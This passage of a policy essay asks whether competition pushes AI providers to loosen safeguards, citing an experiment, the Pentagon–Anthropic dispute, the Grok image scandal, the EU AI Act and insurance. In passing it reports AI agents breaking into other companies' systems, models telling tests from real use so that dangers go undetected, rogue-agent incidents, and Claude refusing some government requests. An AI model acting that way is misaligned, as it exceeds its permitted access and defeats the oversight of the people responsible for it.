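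Evidence on whether businesses will pay more for stricter settings is much harder to find. Awan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the business market. This is weak evidence that businesses reward caution. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic and benefits from such a finding, and businesses could have chosen Anthropic's models because they were good at writing code. Most of the organisations surveyed also used several models at once, so even an accurate market share wouldn't show which safeguards they wanted.

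More convincing evidence would come from businesses choosing between strict and loose versions of the same model at different prices. Without it, the argument that business customers will keep standards from falling depends on the reasonable but untested assumption that they want to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment.

### A race game in the laboratory

Whether standards fall also depends on how providers react to one another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with a game, analysing the decisions of 338 people recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending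 after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

The player who had moved furthest won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk of a setback rose with how often the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later.

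The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe each earn 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. A player who makes one unsafe move against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 if there is no setback. The risk of a setback from that move is under 7% when the maximum risk is 60%, which gives an expected payoff of about 103. When the maximum is 90%, the risk is 10% and the expected payoff is about 99. One unsafe move is therefore very tempting in both cases. But if both players are unsafe throughout and the maximum is 90%, each can expect only 6.8.

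The clearest other pattern in the data was that people reacted to their rivals. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the participant would play unsafe next.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just played safe, a one-step lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of unsafe play, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis included the participant's first move. When the participant had just played unsafe and the rival safe, the estimate pointed slightly the other way, with leaders more likely to play unsafe again. Because the researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions failed, another experiment would need to confirm them. The patterns also don't prove that a rival's move caused the response,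 since each choice depends on everything earlier in the game.

The game can't show whether looser safeguards are profitable in a real market, because its rules made unsafe play profitable from the start. Like Armstrong's model, it had a single large prize and no customers who could leave a careless company. Setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk.

The experiment is more informative about what happens when rivals can see each other's choices, as AI providers can when a competitor changes its published settings. Participants saw every move their rival made, and they were more likely to switch to safe play after the rival played safe. Those who made an unsafe move in the first round tended to play unsafe more often later. Seeing a rival's choices can therefore spread restraint as well as risk-taking, and the first few moves may affect which one spreads.

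## Cases in which customers or rivals pressed providers to loosen

### The Pentagon's demand for every lawful use

In autumn 2025 the American military, which has more leverage over providers than most customers do, asked Anthropic to let it use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

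The military's version, Claude Gov, had fewer protections than Anthropic's commercial service, which can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. Apart from the model's training, the main limit was the usage terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

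By January 2026, Anthropic had loosened its usage terms for the military to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. During talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all remaining restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

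Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic was also concerned that the laws governing surveillance were written without AI in mind. If an agency lawfully bought location records on a million people, its analysts might look closely at a few hundred of them, whereas a model could write a profile of every one without anybody breaking the law.

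The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer under attack may not have time to call.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

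### The terms other providers accepted

Hegseth had alternatives. Axios had reported that week that xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok models in classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI made its own deal hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The terms OpenAI published that weekend also allowed all lawful purposes. They barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control, and they required any surveillance to follow existing law. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

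OpenAI's clause on weapons therefore depends on what the law and Pentagon policy require, while Anthropic's two bans would apply even to lawful uses. But OpenAI said it would run its models on its own cloud service with its own safety checks, which gave it technical control that Anthropic lacked. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won the business, but outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's safeguards work on classified systems.

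### From a lost contract to a blacklist

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. In a supporting memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that media reports Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told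 the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use.

The day after Hegseth signed, Michael told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage military systems.

The effects spread beyond the Pentagon. Eight civilian agencies ordered an end to their use of Claude, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the label. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

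### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. The appeals court compared a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

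Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and was arguing instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin found that the government had violated the right to free speech by punishing the company for public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law Hegseth cited covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, and Lin held that Anthropic didn't fit that description. But she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

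Critics of the ruling thought Lin had underestimated the military's problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

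The appeals court took a similar view on 25 September, when it upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law behind it covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the judges also noted that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests. In one such case, which Lin had also considered, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

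| | August ruling | September ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whom the law covers | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
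| Why the government acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Outcome | Label struck down | Label upheld |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The surviving label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems, including those that contractors supply. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The September ruling didn't revive either ban.

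The courts disagree about motive. Considering the same weeks of negotiation, Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court found an ordinary reaction to a refused contract term. Lin relied partly on posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology and imposed much wider bans than a procurement dispute required. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower exclusion, which a refused term more plausibly explains.

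Neither ruling is final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling.

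### Losing a customer and being punished

If the Pentagon had only switched to OpenAI, this would have been a clear case of a customer moving to a provider with looser terms, and Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. If that means at least $2 billion, the punishment could cost at least 20 times as much as losing the agreement. This ratio is rough because the estimate is Anthropic's own and the military also paid for Claude through contractors.

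A penalty of this kind makes staying strict less profitable in the earlier example of two providers. Without the penalty, staying strict earned more than loosening if more than 10 customers would leave a provider that loosened. If the government charges any strict provider 20, a strict provider with a strict rival earns 30 instead of 50, while loosening still earns 60 minus the customers who leave. Staying strict then earns more only if more than 30 customers would leave. The American government made it expensive to keep a standard above the legal minimum, which is the opposite of how European ports make it expensive to run a ship below the standard.

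Such a penalty can loosen safeguards even without competition, and the threat to use the Defense Production Act would have worked against a monopoly too. But the Pentagon could ban Claude more easily because rivals offered other models it could use. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, pointed out that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label. By her reasoning, the case may discourage even providers that have never had a dispute with the government from refusing its demands.

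Anthropic had earlier given up most of its restrictions in private negotiations with a customer that could use another provider. This attracted less attention than later events, but it best fits a race to the bottom. The customer asked before Anthropic conceded, as competition would produce, but that doesn't prove competition was the cause, because Anthropic may have thought those uses acceptable anyway.

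Some customers, however, moved toward a stricter provider. The weekend after the ban, Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. These consumers could switch for free, and some may have downloaded Claude only because it was in the news, so the ranking is weak evidence of whether businesses would pay for a stricter provider. But it suggests that looser terms sometimes drive some customers away.

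### Sexual content in ChatGPT and Grok

OpenAI's plan to allow sexual content shows pressure from ordinary users. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that restrictions meant to protect people in mental distress had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others. He announced that OpenAI would allow verified adults to get erotica from December.

xAI already offered such content. In the summer of 2025 it had introduced flirtatious companion characters and an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode. A rival's looser setting therefore came before OpenAI's announcement, but Altman's stated reason was that OpenAI should treat adults like adults. Users' complaints could have led to the same decision if xAI had never existed.

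OpenAI delayed the launch to the first quarter of 2026 while it worked on estimating users' ages, then postponed it again in March. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns.

By then xAI's image tools had caused an international scandal. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

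Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations in January 2026. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

Blocking a service is the closest AI regulation has come to detaining a ship, because the provider loses a market until it fixes the fault. The blocking of Grok, like the expansion of port inspections after the *Amoco Cadiz* spill, came after the damage. It also depended on the harm being visible. Grok posted its images publicly, but a private app that produced the same pictures might have escaped notice for much longer.

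The two companies' products also differed in whom they could hurt. An erotic story written for a consenting adult may harm a vulnerable user or a child who gets past the age check, but it has no obvious victim outside the conversation. A fake nude of a real person always harms someone who had no say in the provider's settings. OpenAI could have carried out its plan without copying the worst of what xAI allowed.

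OpenAI's retreat counts against the simplest version of the race-to-the-bottom argument, since the company held back a looser setting that a rival was already selling. It is unclear whether the Grok scandal influenced that decision, because the problems with age checks and the objections inside the company would have been enough to explain it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition can also weaken the promises a company makes about its future models. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards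 more protective than the other developer's.

As in the earlier repeated game, the threat of a response could discourage a rival from loosening first, but only if the rival expects to lose business when OpenAI follows. A developer that releases its model's parameters for free, or cares mainly about finishing first, may not mind OpenAI following. In that case, the clause only lets the least careful developer lower OpenAI's standard, though not all the way to that developer's own.

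Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, the same day that Amodei met Hegseth. The policy had committed the company to pause training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promised a delay only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

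In this case, a senior executive named competitors as a reason, so we don't need to infer the cause from the order of events. The reasoning has some support, since in Gan's model, too, one lab slowing down alone reduces the danger much less than a common rule would. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody keeps the promise. Kaplan's explanation might also be incomplete, since blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting that a promise was expensive or badly designed.

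No customer had asked for this change, and it didn't loosen any setting in Claude. In the same week, Anthropic weakened a promise about developing models and refused to weaken two restrictions on using them, so a single label such as "strict provider" wouldn't describe both decisions.

Other companies may have made changes similar to Anthropic's. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on a third-party review, which found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. This doesn't establish that rivals were the reason at those other companies, because a company might also drop a protocol that had proved useless or been replaced by a better one.

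### Providers that accepted a cost

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made its weights public the following month. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, and that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is one of the few protections that can still work after its weights are released.

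Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement over its previous model, which had scored 33% (9.5 of 57.5 points). The new model is still far better at hacking than the old one, and a determined user could train some of the missing knowledge back in. Moonshot also lost little of its competitive position. On 3 December the model led all open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher. Providers may find restraint easiest when it removes an ability that most customers don't need.

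OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) gives safety as the reason. By cancelling a finished model, OpenAI lost its sales and let rivals attract customers who wanted it. The loss probably lasted only weeks, because OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Even so, competition from Anthropic and Google didn't lead the company to release an unsafe model.

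The companies may have made these decisions partly out of self-interest. An AI model that helped criminals break into a hospital could lead to lawsuits, new laws or a ban, and a company that expects this has a reason to hold back, as the economic models predict.

### Why publicised cases cannot give a rate

Providers resisted pressure in about half of these cases, but that is very weak evidence of how often they resist in general, because journalists don't report a representative sample.

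Published cases can overstate how often providers refuse to loosen their terms. Suppose customers ask for looser terms 1,000 times in a year, and providers agree 900 times and refuse 100 times. Agreements are usually quiet, so suppose the public learns of 1% of them, or nine. Refusals sometimes lead to lawsuits or angry posts, so suppose the public learns of 20% of them, or 20. Refusals would then make up 69% of the published cases, even though providers refused only 10% of requests.

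The bias could also run the other way, making loosening look more common than it is. When a provider weakens a published promise, reporters can compare the new version with the old one, but a decision in a meeting to reject a looser setting leaves no public trace. Nobody can tell which bias is larger without knowing how many decisions of each kind go unreported.

Counting cases also requires deciding what counts as a case. The Pentagon dispute could count as one refusal, or as two refusals and a longer list of concessions. OpenAI's plan for adult content would have counted as loosening in October 2025 and as restraint in March 2026. A dispute with a customer that can ban a provider from government work is also weak evidence about the crime-fiction company, whose complaint about a blocked chapter newspapers would never report.

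A better estimate would be based on a complete list of requests, such as every application to Microsoft to switch off a filter, with counts of how many were approved and how many rejected applicants then changed provider.

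## Which arrangements could hold a minimum for AI safeguards

Four features keep most ships above a minimum standard. Governments have written one set of safety rules into treaties, and inspectors not chosen by the shipowner check that ships follow them. A ship that fails inspection can be delayed in port for days or lose the right to enter ports. Under the "no more favourable treatment" clause, port states also apply the rules to ships from countries that never joined the treaties.

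No AI arrangement now in force has all four features working. The table compares the main arrangements with shipping and adds two that are only proposals.

| Arrangement | One written standard | Outside inspection | Loss of market access | Applies to those who never signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship safety treaties and port inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in members' ports |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In part | Allowed; mostly questions so far | Allowed; not used by late November 2026 | Yes, for anyone supplying the EU |
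| Californian and New York laws | In part | Very little | No, only fines | Yes, above a size limit |
| White House accord | No | By auditors the companies hire | No | No |
| Agreement among providers | Possible | Possible | No | No |
| Compulsory insurance (proposed) | Set by insurers | By insurers | Yes, if uninsured companies can't operate | Yes, within the country |
| Certification of countries (proposed) | Yes | Yes, of governments | Yes, through trade limits | Yes |

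### Europe's law and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the shipping model, because it binds anyone who wants to sell in a large market. Companies that offer general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), makers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

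A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but the Act still applies to it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that a provider can sign the code or meet the aims of its three chapters some other way. Foreign providers that supply the European market must also comply, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Moving its headquarters abroad therefore wouldn't exempt a provider that still supplies that market.

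The written standard is only partly shared, because under the code each signatory must decide how much risk it will accept and justify the decision. Two providers could both comply and still refuse different requests.

The European Commission says its AI Office treats talks with providers as its "first tool of choice", but the office can also demand information, get access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce a risk. It has begun inspections by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity.

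The AI Office then turned to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented this as the law's first real test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. In November the Commission was still asking the two companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example by verifying test results.

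Checking a model may also be harder than checking a ship, where a defect such as a corroded hull is still there during an inspection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which means a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. In the earlier example of two providers, when no customer would leave over a loose setting, the expected penalty had to exceed 10 to keep a provider strict. A provider that loosened alone had 65 customers and so a turnover of 65. A 3% fine would cost it about 2, which wouldn't deter it even if the regulator caught it every time. If a quarter of its customers were in Europe and the Commission shut it out for a year, it would lose about 16. That would deter it if it expected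 to be caught more than about 62% of the time. The example assumes a large reward for loosening, so a fine might be enough where the reward is smaller, but exclusion is still the stronger threat, as it is for ships.

The Commission has begun to mention its power to remove AI models from the market. In September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Nobody knows yet whether the Commission would remove a model that thousands of European businesses depend on. Ports detain hundreds of ships a year, but each detention inconveniences few people besides the owner and the cargo's buyers. Withdrawing a leading AI model would disrupt far more people.

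Most of these duties concern severe harm and don't cover the filters that customers adjust, so they don't determine whether the crime-fiction company may loosen its filter for threats and murder scenes. One important exception is the EU's ban, since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people who haven't consented, under amendments described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban turns a fixed protection that each provider used to define for itself into a legal minimum, so a rival of Grok can no longer legally compete for European customers by offering to undress strangers in images.

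Enforcement of the ban will probably be uneven. The AI Office supervises a product when one company made both the product and its underlying model, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. The crime-fiction company, which builds on someone else's model, would answer to a national authority. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, although the deadline had passed the previous August. If some national authorities are slow or lenient, customers may have reason to prefer those countries, just as owners of bad ships have reason to prefer lenient ports.

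### State laws in America

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours.

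These laws require companies to have a standard but don't specify what it should be. A developer with a weak plan complies as long as it publishes the plan and follows it. The laws could still slow a race toward weaker safeguards, because a company that loosens its plan has to do so publicly, and rivals and customers can respond.

The state penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeat violation. For a company with $10 billion in sales, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million. The state laws' future is also uncertain, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

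### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits each company to strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee that reviews the auditor's findings, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also said the companies were "going to be policing each other".

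The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Many business customers reach AI models through the two companies' large cloud services. Nothing in the accord affects companies that stay out, so it lacks the clause that made shipping treaties hard to avoid.

At first the accord also had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. They set no deadline for auditors to finish.

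The "minimum standards" may not set a common minimum. The White House's phrase, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which seems to let each company write its own. The controls respond to the summer's hacking incidents and are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They have little to do with which safeguards customers may switch off.

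Auditors are better than self-assessment, but each AI company will choose and pay its own. Shipowners also choose and pay the classification societies that inspect their ships, but when an owner switches societies, the leading ones pass the ship's record to the new society. No such rule yet applies when an AI company dismisses a strict auditor. Port inspectors also check the societies' work, while nobody is due to check the AI auditors.

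A separate American scheme asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). This could become a real inspection, but the government has kept the rules confidential. A coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy weakens inspection because customers can't react to results they never see. In shipping, much of the pressure on a bad ship comes from charterers and insurers who read the published detention records.

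According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws", and at least one bill in Congress goes further. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. In October, the White House ordered the leading companies to disclose any incidents involving rogue AI agents. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes the order as the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of them.

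### Why providers cannot simply agree among themselves

In the two-provider example, both companies earned 45 after loosening and would have earned 50 if both had stayed strict. The obvious remedy is a contract in which each promises to stay strict. Many companies already make individual promises. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but one company can't hold another to these promises.

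American antitrust law makes such a promise risky. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and companies that jointly refuse certain customers' requests are agreeing not to compete on something customers want. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on its members competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court answered that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

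On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Companies may legally make the same choice separately, so the subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed. Even a weak case could lead company lawyers to advise against further discussion of safety with rivals.

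Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work needn't wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Safety agreements call for caution because outsiders can't easily tell them from cartels. If the main providers agreed to refuse working instructions for nerve agents, almost no honest customer would lose anything. But if they agreed to keep violence filters at medium, the crime-fiction company would lose its last alternative and the providers would lose fewer sales to one another. An antitrust exemption limited to a short list of severe harms would cover the first agreement but not the second. Providers can also avoid the problem by asking for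 a law, since American courts protect joint lobbying and obeying a statute isn't conspiracy.

### App stores, payment companies and other gatekeepers

Private companies can enforce minimum safeguards if AI providers need their services. This has changed an AI company's safeguards in at least one documented case. In May 2025 Civitai, a website where people share and run image-generating models, banned models and images that depict real people. Its card processor had decided to stop serving it, and Civitai told users that new payment companies required the ban before talks could continue, 404 Media reported. Civitai also cited new laws, so the payment companies weren't the only cause.

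404 Media reported that by July users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, another hosting site, which resembles flag-hopping. The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, but it didn't remove them. Payment companies have no leverage over a model that people can download for free. They are also accountable to nobody for what they choose to block, and they may cut off lawful material because it is embarrassing.

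App stores could enforce a minimum more effectively on phones, where Apple and Google control most of the distribution. But removing an app would leave the provider's website and developer interface running. A business that connects its own software to a model doesn't go through an app store, although the product it builds might.

Cloud platforms are better placed to impose conditions on business customers. Microsoft already requires approval before anyone turns off the filters on OpenAI's models. But as long as the same cloud also offers models whose filters any customer can disable, this condition mainly protects one product rather than setting a minimum. Clouds also compete with one another, so a strict cloud, like a strict provider, risks losing customers to more permissive rivals.

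Government buyers have the most leverage, and they can use it to weaken or strengthen safeguards. The Pentagon used its leverage to get Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions, then punished it for keeping two. A government could also refuse to buy from providers that lack certain protections, as oil companies refuse to hire tankers that do poorly in inspections. That would raise standards only for as long as the buyer wanted, whereas port inspectors enforce rules that a new government can't quietly reverse.

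### Insurance and strict liability

Compulsory insurance for oil spills also gives insurers a reason to care about a ship's condition. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm and when they increase it. Insurance can increase harm through moral hazard, in which a company takes less care once someone else will pay. Insurers can reduce harm by charging risky companies more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them.

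The benefit is greatest when a company could cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a provider is worth $10 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the provider can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year but the provider's expected loss by only $50 million, so the provider wouldn't buy it.

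If the law required full insurance and the premium matched the risk, the provider would pay $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. Spending $200 million on the precaution would then save the provider $300 million overall. This works only if the insurer can see whether the provider took the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the provider again has no reason to act.

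Trout expects the market to achieve this only with help. Insurers may underprice the risk to win business, which would create another race to the bottom, this time among insurers. The article therefore recommends mandatory insurance limited to catastrophic risks, with one specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally owned jointly by them. Developers would not be allowed to insure themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company that has an interest in such proposals but didn't fund the research.

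According to the article, insurers have less scope to reduce small risks and accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, because market competition already discourages those. This matches Tsoy's model, in which the travel agency loses bookings when its chatbot makes mistakes. Insurance would most help people whom ordinary competition does not protect.

Insurance matters only if someone can be made to pay, so its supporters often want strict liability too. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, as the owner of a tiger does in many places. In the two-provider example, strict liability was enough to make loosening safeguards unprofitable.

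Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. For example, a provider that must pay for harm caused by the crime-fiction app may prefer to run its own fiction app, where it controls the instructions and knows the users. Proof is also a problem, because a victim can sue only if someone traces the poison recipe to the app and then to the model, and a poisoner has a strong reason to delete the conversation.

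### Certifying countries instead of companies

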